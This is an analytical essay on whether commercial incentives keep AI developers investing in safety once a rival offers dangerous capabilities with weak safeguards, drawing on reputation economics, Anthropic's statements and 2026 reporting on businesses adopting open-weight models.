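# Do market incentives sustain AI safety investment once a competitor offers dangerous capabilities without restraint?

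## What counts as safety investment, and who benefits from it?

AI safety investment is the money, staff time, computing power, delay and lost sales that a company accepts to lower the risk of harm from its AI models. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People in these companies often say that safety is good business because customers, staff and regulators reward the careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's strategy as showing that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies come to compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its safety standards because the others do, or may. Predicting which race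 a market will produce is hard even when all the competitors are fairly careful, and harder once one of them sells or gives away a dangerous capability with very weak safeguards or none.

### What developers pay for

Developers spend some of their safety budget on finding out what a model can do. They run capability evaluations, which are standardised tests of whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they use red teams, people who play the attacker and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. They also build safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and vetting users before giving them access. Alignment research, the attempt to make models behave as their makers intend, uses researchers and computing power that could have gone into a stronger product.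 Security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty practices of this kind, including bug bounties and protection for whistleblowers.

Safety investment can also take the form of delay. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this is a lot of time because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

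A developer can also turn customers away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts how Anthropic would not open its models to all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that federal agencies had orders to stop using the company's technology. Whether such a refusal is safety or politics is debatable, but the company gave up sales rather than supply a use it objected to.

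### Reliability, misuse and catastrophe

These expenses benefit different people. Reliability, meaning that the model does its job without serious mistakes, benefits the buyer. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for a more reliable chatbot.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds an economic model around cases like this one. A single provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms use it to cut their costs. The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

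c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, β measures how quickly more data reduces them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. Each addition of data lowers the cost by less than the one before. A firm with lower costs also takes business from its rivals, so competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it receives in fees only part of the value its safety work creates.

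So competition can raise safety, at least among the businesses that use a model. But Tsoy's formula includes harm from accidents only to the extent that the firm loses reputation or pays penalties for it, and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates third-party harm with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. Bad brakes can injure the driver, who paid for the car and will hesitate to buy the brand again, but they can also injure a pedestrian who never bought anything from Volkswagen. Economists call the pedestrian's injury a negative externality, a harm to someone who is neither buyer nor seller. Unless courts, regulators or public anger make such injuries expensive for the manufacturer, a firm that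 considers only its profits will spend too little on preventing them.

Protection against misuse mostly benefits third parties, so it is harder to sell than car brakes, which protect the driver as well as pedestrians. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the user wants the picture and the person shown in it is harmed. A safeguard makes the product worse for that user. Honest users gain little from it directly, and they lose out when a filter meant to stop attackers blocks a legitimate request. Even a customer who fears becoming a victim has little reason to pay extra. A bank, for example, doesn't want criminals to have help in attacking banks, but buying its own AI from a careful supplier doesn't stop criminals from buying theirs from a careless one.

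Precaution against catastrophe aims to prevent the largest disasters, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, or developers losing control of a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties the danger of losing control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Such care benefits everyone, including the developer's own customers and shareholders. But people who paid nothing for it benefit just as much, so each buyer does best by letting others pay.

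The developer's own exposure is limited as well. Askell and colleagues note that if a company's losses stop at what it is able to pay, it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to govern frontier AI, finds little sign that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might do. It attributes underinvestment instead to competition that favours the short term, and to safety research having high upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to others. The two sources probably disagree because they have different scales of harm in mind. A rich company can pay for a bad accident, but Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its October 2026 filing, as Nolan reports, that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, might lack the capacity to cover the harm from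 a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the same filing has little about the risks to everybody else. A prospectus is written for investors, so the imbalance isn't improper, but it does reflect what shareholders have reason to ask about.

In practice, the same investment can serve both public safety and the developer's commercial interests. Guarding a model's weights keeps a dangerous tool from criminals and protects an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A developer would pay for much of that security even if it gave no thought to the public. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully helps to sell it and may help to keep it under control. Measures without such a commercial benefit, like refusing a paying user or holding back a finished model, are the real test of market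 incentives.

### What a rival without restraint offers

Dangerous capabilities include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as well as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. A rival may offer them through a hosted model that refuses very little. The rival runs this model on its own computers, and users send it requests over the internet, so the rival could still watch for abuse, close accounts or tighten the safeguards later. It has chosen not to, but a large customer or a government might persuade it to do so.

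An open-weight model differs because anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights published together with the training data and code. Once the weights are out, a user can undo the model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A user can also delete the code that blocks harmful uses. The developer sees none of this and cannot make anyone install a correction. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which deters casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still use any copy that somebody kept.

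Not every open-weight release is reckless. Open-weight models let poorer institutions do research they could not otherwise afford, and they let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Developers can also build in some protection before release. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models stayed below its high-risk thresholds even after attempts to fine-tune them for harm. An open-weight developer becomes an unrestrained rival when it publishes a model that has a dangerous capability and is protected only by refusals that are easy to remove.

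How much this matters commercially depends on how good the free model is. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. In 2026, developers released capable models with weak safeguards for anyone to download, so such competitors now exist.

### Where the question comes from

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, described the problem in 2019, before there was much of a market to observe. They began with ordinary product safety. Companies make safe products because buyers prefer them, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. Under ideal conditions, with companies and buyers both well informed about the risks, these pressures should produce the right amount of safety.

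AI falls short of those conditions. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Companies also find the risk hard to measure, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety in good faith. Many of the harms fall on third parties. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Very fast progress would make these problems worse, since lawsuits and customer complaints arrive only after the damage.

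Competition then weakens incentives that were already weak. Suppose that finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and that money spent on safety does less for speed than money spent elsewhere. One company trims its testing and moves up the field. The others have now slipped back, so they trim theirs. When all have done so, each holds roughly the position it started from, with a more dangerous product. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: every company would prefer the outcome in which all were careful, yet each has reason to cut corners given what it expects of the rest. At the extreme, companies could cut so far that winning is barely worth it even to the winner. (Formal race models, which other researchers have built, ask when this reasoning holds.)

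Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they concede that latecomers in many industries do better by learning from the pioneer's mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together have made safety failures expensive enough to keep minimum safety levels tolerable. The outcome therefore depends on institutions, and AI had few of them in 2019.

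"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposes cooperation as the solution, and argues that it is easier when companies trust one another and when a careful company loses little if the others fail to reciprocate. An unrestrained rival makes both conditions harder to meet. The collective action problem also assumes that companies prefer an industry in which everyone is careful, and such a rival may not. Some companies give their models away for reasons that have little to do with finishing first, and the paper's argument applies less well to them.

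Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion with more official weight. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and what would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice.

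Bengio and colleagues say only "may" because they are summarising other people's research, and they do not measure how much competition has reduced safety. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to handle serious risks from their most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues see only limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work over the long term. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most of the documents are recent and no standard external audit exists. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. This evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether market incentives are sustaining safety.

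### What would count as an answer

Market incentives sustain safety investment only if careful developers keep funding protections against misuse and catastrophe after a competitor offers the same capabilities without restraint. Their spending would also have to keep up with the risk of their own models, which grows as the models become more capable, so a rising budget might not be enough. And the reason for the spending would have to be commercial, for example that buyers accept higher prices or more refusals, or that good researchers prefer to work for careful developers. More spending on reliability would not be enough to show that markets sustain safety investment, because buyers want reliable models anyway.

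Market incentives do not sustain safety investment if developers drop safeguards, shorten their tests or loosen their written commitments because of the rival. Nor do they sustain it if safeguards survive only because a law requires them or because the owners are willing to lose money. That last case is easy to mistake for a market success. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study the worst case, and say they do not find this assumption plausible. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. If Anthropic stays careful while a rival does not, market incentives may explain little of its behaviour. The same behaviour from a company with no such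 duty, and no particular wish to be careful, would be much stronger evidence that market incentives sustain safety investment.

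## Why would safety be good business, and does the market reward it?

Anthropic's executives argue most openly that safety sells. At Stanford's business school in the spring of 2026, a student asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, how she managed the tension between safety and revenue. She replied that most of the revenue comes from businesses, which don't want a model that makes up more facts or gives harmful answers (McDowell, 2026). Because businesses dislike risk, she said, safety helps sell the product. In a December 2025 interview with WIRED, she had compared Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's crash tests. A failed test sounds bad, but buyers who learn that the carmaker then fixed the problem have a reason to choose that car.

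Anthropic chose business customers partly because of the incentives they create. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports Dario Amodei's view that companies selling to consumers tend to end up depending on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A bank, by contrast, pays for finished work and doesn't want its staff addicted to the software.

Dario Amodei also describes how the reward might spread from one company to others. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it, and once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He likens this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it, and he thinks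 people underestimate it. He also calls the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", and he admits that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, although leading speeds up the whole field.

Daniela Amodei also limited her claim at Stanford, saying that safety and revenue were entirely aligned "until pretty recently". She said models now improve so quickly that Anthropic needs time to find out how dangerous they are, and customers don't want to wait. Her example was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic withheld a new class of model, Mythos, from general release because of what attackers might do with it. Customers agreed that cyber defence mattered but still wanted the model. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) also quotes her calling it uncomfortable to tell them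 no. She explained the refusal by appealing to Anthropic's mission and to responsibility, and did not argue that waiting would be profitable.

So the business case, as its own advocates describe it, is mainly a case for reliability. The car comparison has the same limit, since crash tests mostly measure what happens to the people inside the car, who usually include the buyer. On misuse, Daniela Amodei relied on something other than customers. Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission. If safety were always profitable, the company would have had nothing to give up, unless it was building a reputation that would earn back the money later.

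### When a reputation is worth protecting

A customer can't inspect a model's safeguards before signing a contract, so it has to rely on the developer's reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises and its managers place no value on honesty itself. Klein and Leffler showed that the fear of losing future customers, the only penalty such a seller faces, is enough only if honest selling brings in more than it costs, year after year. A firm that just breaks even gains by selling poor goods at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay extra for quality they can't check, so nobody supplies it. A price above cost solves the problem if the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

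For an AI developer, a simple version of this condition fits on one line. Suppose that a company earns P a year while it stays safe, and a larger sum, C, once it has secretly cut its safety work. Each year there is a probability q that somebody discovers the cut, and discovery ends the company's profits for good. A dollar next year is worth d dollars today, where d is a little less than 1. Staying safe forever is then worth P / (1 − d). Cutting is worth C / (1 − d(1 − q)), because the company goes on collecting C only for as long as nobody finds out. Staying safe is worth at least as much as cutting when

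q ≥ ((1 − d) / d) × (C/P − 1)

If a company earns $100 million a year when safe and $120 million after cutting safety, and d is 0.9, the threshold is 0.111 × 0.2, or about a 2.2% chance of discovery each year. Staying safe is worth $1 billion. If the yearly chance of discovery is 1%, cutting is worth about $1.1 billion, so the company will cut. If the chance is 10%, cutting is worth only about $630 million. The low threshold supports the business case for safety, because even a purely selfish company will stay careful when the chance of discovery is above it.

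The claim that safety pays while the public and governments are watching means that q stays above this threshold. If journalists lose interest, or a government closes the office that tests models, q falls. The company's most profitable policy may then change even though its managers, products and customers stay the same. Disclosure laws raise q. Dario Amodei has argued that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that the public and scientists can see the risks better.

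The 2.2% threshold is optimistic, however, because it assumes that discovery ruins the company. If the company instead survives, returns to its old safety standard and earns $90 million a year from then on instead of $100 million, the threshold rises to about 22%. This is the yearly gain from cutting safety ($20 million) divided by the yearly loss after discovery ($10 million), multiplied by the same 0.111. The threshold is also higher for an impatient company. If a company values next year's profits at only half of this year's, perhaps because it expects the market to be settled soon, the threshold is 20% even if discovery would ruin it.

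Klein and Leffler make the generous assumption that buyers talk freely to one another, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. They note that if buyers forget, or new ones arrive knowing nothing, the price premium has to be larger. They also note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, they lose trust in the whole industry, so each firm bears only part of the cost of its own cheating. This applies to AI misuse, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether he used one at all.

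Carl Shapiro, another economist, worked out how large the premium must be. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, shows that good products must sell for more than they cost, both to deter sellers from cutting quality and to repay them for building a name. The formula in the earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, is

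price = cost of the good product + r × (cost of the good product − cost of the worst product allowed)

where r is the interest rate over one period of production. If the good product costs 100 to make, the worst one 80, and r is 10%, a premium of 2 keeps the seller honest. That assumes buyers always learn the true quality after one period. When they learn it only some of the time, r has to be divided by the chance that they do. With one chance in ten, the premium rises to 20. With one in fifty it is 100, and the honest product must sell for twice what it costs to make. Shapiro's example of a quality that buyers find hard to detect even after purchase is safety features.

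The same formula gives a reason for legal minimum standards. A stricter minimum raises the cost of making the worst product a firm may sell. A firm then saves less by cheating, so buyers can pay a smaller premium to keep it honest. Without such regulation or better information, the market provides lower quality than fully informed buyers would get. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) finds that sellers who choose their quality once and for all settle below that level because reputation rewards good work only after a delay.

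The chance of discovery, q, differs greatly between the three kinds of safety. A business that runs thousands of requests a day through a model soon notices if it becomes less reliable, so q is close to 1. A weaker filter against misuse may go unnoticed for years unless an outside tester or a journalist looks for it, because customers who were annoyed by the stricter filter won't complain about the change. Poor precautions against catastrophe may be discovered only when the catastrophe happens, and by then losing future customers is no longer much of a punishment.

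### What business buyers pay for

Sales figures at the end of 2025 seemed to support the business case for safety. Kahn reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put the company's share of the business market at about a third, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes those figures and points out that it has more than a million business customers of its own. Safety played some part in Anthropic's sales. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, says that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt that its model, Claude, was more secure. Many business customers also believe that Claude is harder to talk into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining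 how to make a bioweapon.

Leaked secrets and hate speech embarrass the buyer, while a bioweapon mostly threatens other people. But much of the same training and filtering protects against all three, so a bank that pays to protect its secrets also unintentionally pays for some protection against bioweapons. This is the most favourable evidence on buyers for the business case, because customers reward protection against misuse as a by-product of protecting themselves. They don't reward all of it, since the bank still gains nothing when the developer refuses someone else's dangerous request, and it loses something when the developer holds back a model it could have used.

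Kahn attributes Anthropic's growth mostly to performance. The design company Figma picked Claude for a new product because it wrote better code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug company Novo Nordisk used a system built around Claude to cut the time needed to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Even when Anthropic's staff talk about trust, they often mean reliable performance. Kate Jensen, who ran its business in the Americas, said that customers trust Claude to work, and explained that they ask whether it follows instructions and rarely makes things up.

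Kahn also thought that price could become Anthropic's weak point, since rivals were considerably cheaper and Chinese companies were giving away powerful coding models. Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor relied heavily on Claude, angered many users by raising its prices in June 2025 and partly blamed Anthropic. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it had used Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to help build its own coding agent. Another start-up, Lindy, had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools for models from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, attributed the shift to cost, capability and the availability of open-source models.

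Larger and more cautious industries then began moving to open-weight models. Harvey, which counts OpenAI among its investors, sells AI tools to lawyers, who have good reason to care about mistakes and confidentiality. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the price of running models pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to about minus 50% by June 2026, which means it was spending about $1.50 to serve each dollar of sales. The margin became positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters was moving document-review work from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family. Thomson Reuters' technology chief, Joel Hron, said that a strong open model with deep specialisation could do the job at lower cost.

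Most office work doesn't need the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to fifty times less. An investor quoted in the article expects open-source models to eventually handle 95% of business queries, with the rest perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. This forecast is a guess by someone with money in the market, but if it is even half right, the developers who pay for the most safeguards will have to fund them from a much smaller share of the work.

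*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by the Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, describes what one buyer wanted from an AI model. Airbnb needed a system to check content against its rules on honest pricing. The system had to answer within 200 milliseconds, thousands of times a minute, at a tolerable cost, and the engineers wanted control over the balance between missed violations and false alarms. A small open-weight model, trained further on Airbnb's own examples, matched the quality of the leading commercial models at about 1% of the cost. Airbnb plainly cares about reliability, because a false alarm blocks a legitimate listing. Protection against misuse wasn't among the requirements and didn't need to be, since nobody can plan an attack with a system that only scores listings. So a buyer like this isn't choosing a low price over safeguards, because the job doesn't call for any.

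The most thorough look at such decisions comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose chairmen object to American companies using Chinese models. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating the practice in April 2026. In a letter that month to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, they quoted his explanation that he chose Qwen over American models because it was "fast and cheap" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). By July they had conceded, in a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, that businesses might have sensible reasons for using Chinese models. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists these as competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

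The chairmen's final report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, as well as classified briefings and talks with AI developers and security executives. The chairmen conclude that firms from start-ups to the Fortune 500 are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and nearly as good as the best. They also find much of this use hard to track, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. This is a serious problem for the reputation argument, because users can't punish a careless developer if they don't know who it is.

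The chairmen compare the trend to an older one. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned publicly that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American security. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Everybody had heard the warning, so q in the formula was not the problem. Being found out ends a company's profits only if its customers mind, and here the carriers got the savings while the danger, as the committee saw it, was to the country.

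Like the 2012 warning, the 2026 report is mainly about Chinese influence and the security of American networks. Missing safeguards are one worry among several, and both chairmen want American companies to buy American products. They picked companies that had already adopted Chinese models, so the investigation can't show how many others considered the same models and rejected them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, where the danger of misuse is small. Smalley also quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, who says that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. That claim is probably too sweeping, since banks and hospitals steered Salesforce towards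 Anthropic.

Open-weight models were also still far from the norm in business in August, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said they were among the top three topics his clients discussed, but he did not see them in use at scale. They were more popular in highly regulated industries, which complicates the business case for safety. The likely reason is that a firm can run them on its own machines and keep sensitive data there. If so, the most risk-averse customers are seeking protection for themselves, and that caution can lead them away from the developers who do most to protect everyone else.

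### Staff, investors, insurers and courts

Employees may reward safety better than customers do. Researchers can see the test results, the arguments over release dates and the size of the safety team, so a company will struggle to hide cuts to safety work from its own staff. Some of them also care more about catastrophe than a purchasing department does. If skilled staff are scarce and prefer careful employers, a developer has a commercial reason to fund precautions that no customer would pay for.

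The evidence for this is thin, though, and consists largely of Dario Amodei's own account of what recruits told him and how other companies reacted. He hears more from people who accepted his offers than from those who took more money elsewhere. Other companies' greater interest in a practice also doesn't mean they adopted it, and a practice that appeals to candidates does not always lower the risk. Still, Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, so its reputation for caution has at least not kept it from hiring.

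Much the same goes for investors. They valued Anthropic at $183 billion in 2025, while it was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in. Kahn also reports that its annualised revenue was heading for nearly $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. Growth that fast would attract investors to almost any company, so the valuation shows that they will tolerate a developer that spends on safety, but not whether they would pay for the safety spending itself.

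Insurers could in principle do more, because they can charge careless developers higher premiums every year without waiting for a scandal. But they can only charge for losses that the developer might be held liable for and that the insurer could afford to cover. This may exclude a catastrophe, as Anthropic warned its prospective shareholders. Insurance is therefore better suited to rewarding reliability, and perhaps protection against smaller, more traceable misuse.

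Lawsuits can make it expensive for AI developers to harm third parties. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books to train Claude, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company. But copyright law already gave the authors a claim, and they could identify the books and the company that had copied them. Someone who lost their savings in a cyberattack would first have to find out which model the attacker used, and then persuade a judge that its developer should pay for someone else's crime. Until such claims succeed regularly, the risk of being sued gives developers more reason to respect copyright than to pay for filters against hackers.

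### The charge that safety talk is marketing

Some critics doubt that the companies' concern is genuine. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by talking up dangers to win public support for rules it could follow more easily than its competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because a large developer already employs the testers and lawyers a new rule would require, while a smaller one would have to hire them.

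Dario Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and replies that Anthropic has studied the risks, informed the public about them and argued for regulation despite those accusations. Talking about safety has also hurt the company. Kahn notes that Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for the heads of the leading AI and technology companies, and Anthropic later lost government business because it refused to lift its limits on military use. These losses don't prove that the company is sincere, because people also spend money on a reputation when they expect to profit from it, but they make it less likely that safety talk is merely a cheap way to attract customers.

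Talking about safety may not attract customers at all. A Fortune (2026) article on what Dario Amodei might learn from airlines describes how they avoided mentioning safety in their advertising, and even left out mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am was an exception, running a campaign to reassure passengers during the hijackings and bomb threats of the 1980s. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says this persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe" permanently. The article concludes that a company harms itself more by voicing fears about its own product than by keeping quiet. One airline's misfortune is weak evidence about software, and the bankers who asked Salesforce for Claude don't seem to have been deterred. But a critic can't easily claim both that talk of danger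 is clever marketing and that it drives customers away.

Even if safety talk is marketing, the company must believe that some of its customers, recruits or regulators will reward safety, which is what the business case claims. In Klein and Leffler's account, advertising is useful because a firm loses what it spent on its brand if it is caught cheating. Heavy spending on the brand therefore shows buyers that the firm has something to lose. But these audiences can only reward what they see. They can see a published framework, a famous researcher or an essay by the chief executive, but not a slow, tedious check of a training run, so a company that sells its reputation for safety has most reason to spend on visible work.

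Outside inspection would narrow that gap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents, and he has since written that the work has begun. This raises the company's own q in the formula, which it would have little reason to do if it planned to cut safety in secret. Evaluators are less useful when a company cuts safety openly and blames a competitor.

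## What changes when a rival drops its safeguards?

A developer that secretly cuts its safety work risks being found out. Once a competitor has publicly dropped its safeguards, a developer can also cut openly and say it had no choice. But the competitor affects careful companies even before anyone follows it, because it takes some of their customers and their refusals then prevent less harm.

### Who leaves, who stays and who gets the blame

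Some customers leave because they want what the careful company won't sell. Some of them are criminals, and the company is glad to lose them. Legitimate customers whose work looks dangerous are a bigger loss. A security firm that tests its clients' networks needs a model that finds weaknesses and writes code to exploit them, and a vaccine laboratory asks questions about viruses that a terrorist might also ask. When every supplier refused such requests, these customers had to accept the refusal or apply for special access. Some will still go through vetting to stay with the careful company, but others will switch to the rival to avoid the paperwork and waiting.

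Other customers leave because a filter blocked them by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and only 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 malicious ones and about 5,000 honest ones. When honest users vastly outnumber attackers, most of the people blocked by even an accurate filter will be honest. A blocked user who would once have rephrased the question or complained can now paste it into an unrestrained rival's product, and he may move the rest of his work there too, because using two suppliers is a nuisance. Each false alarm therefore loses the careful company more business than before. The company can build a more precise filter, which takes money and time, or loosen the old one until the complaints stop.

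An accident can cost a careful company customers even if somebody else caused it. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, give the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as cases in which one firm's misconduct damaged the reputation of a whole sector. They model a market in which buyers can observe only the average conduct of all the companies. With n companies, one that behaves better raises the average by only 1/n of its own improvement, although it pays the full cost. In their example with identical companies, each chooses a level of ethical conduct, a, that satisfies

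a = v/n + s/(1 + a)

where v is how much buyers value good conduct and s is the strength of the company's own conscience. If v and s are both 1, a monopolist chooses 1.41, one company among four chooses 0.80, and a company in a very crowded market chooses 0.62. In the crowded market, the company's conscience accounts for all of its good conduct and the customers' wishes for none of it.

The result reverses when buyers prefer worse conduct, because a company that misbehaves then gets only 1/n of the reward for it. Splitting the reward this way does little to prevent AI misuse. Users find out within minutes which models refuse their requests, so a permissive company gets the full reward for being permissive, while the whole industry is still likely to share the blame for an attack.

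A reckless rival can also make a careful brand more valuable. When all suppliers refuse roughly the same requests, safety doesn't distinguish them, and a hospital can choose on price. If one supplier becomes known for leaks or a serious accident, the hospital has a reason to ask about safeguards and pay for them. Thanassoulis, in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising in a niche. Cautious buyers could be a careful developer's niche. But a small niche can't bring in enough money to train a frontier model. These buyers also mostly want protection for themselves, so a careful developer benefits more from the contrast when a rival's carelessness endangers the rival's own customers than when it endangers strangers.

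### The reputation formula with a rival in the market

The earlier formula helps to compare these effects. Staying safe pays if the yearly chance of discovery, q, is at least

((1 − d) / d) × (C/P − 1)

The threshold was about 2.2% when a company earned $100 million a year by staying safe (P) and $120 million after cutting safety (C), with d at 0.9. Suppose an unrestrained rival takes customers, so the company would earn $60 million a year by staying safe and $100 million by following the rival. The threshold rises to 0.111 × (100/60 − 1), or about 7.4%.

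Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being caught if it cuts safety. Before the rival arrived, staying safe was worth $1 billion to the company and cutting safety was worth about $830 million. Afterwards, staying safe is worth $600 million and cutting safety about $690 million. The company now does better by cutting safety, even though its managers are no greedier and its chance of being caught is the same.

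Much depends on why the customers left, as these variations on the example show:

| Situation | P ($ million) | C ($ million) | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrestrained rival | 100 | 120 | 2.2% |
| Rival takes 40% of profit whether or not the company cuts safety | 60 | 72 | 2.2% |
| Rival takes $40 million whether or not the company cuts safety | 60 | 80 | 3.7% |
| Cutting safety wins back some of the lost customers | 60 | 100 | 7.4% |
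| Cautious buyers move to the safe company | 130 | 150 | 1.7% |

The threshold rises to 7.4% only if customers left because of the safeguards and dropping them brings some of those customers back. If they left because the rival was cheaper, weaker safeguards won't win them back, and the threshold rises much less or not at all. Most of the business buyers who moved to open-weight models by 2026 gave cost, capability or control as their reasons, which suggests the smaller increases are more realistic for ordinary office work. For cybersecurity or biology, where the safeguards do interfere with the work, 7.4% is more plausible.

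The example also assumes that discovery ruins the company. Ruin becomes less likely when an openly careless competitor is doing well, because its customers have shown they don't mind the carelessness. Suppose a company that gets caught returns to its old standard and loses only a tenth of its profit, earning $54 million a year instead of $60 million. The threshold is then 0.111 × 40/6, or about 74%, compared with 22% for the same one-tenth loss without the rival.

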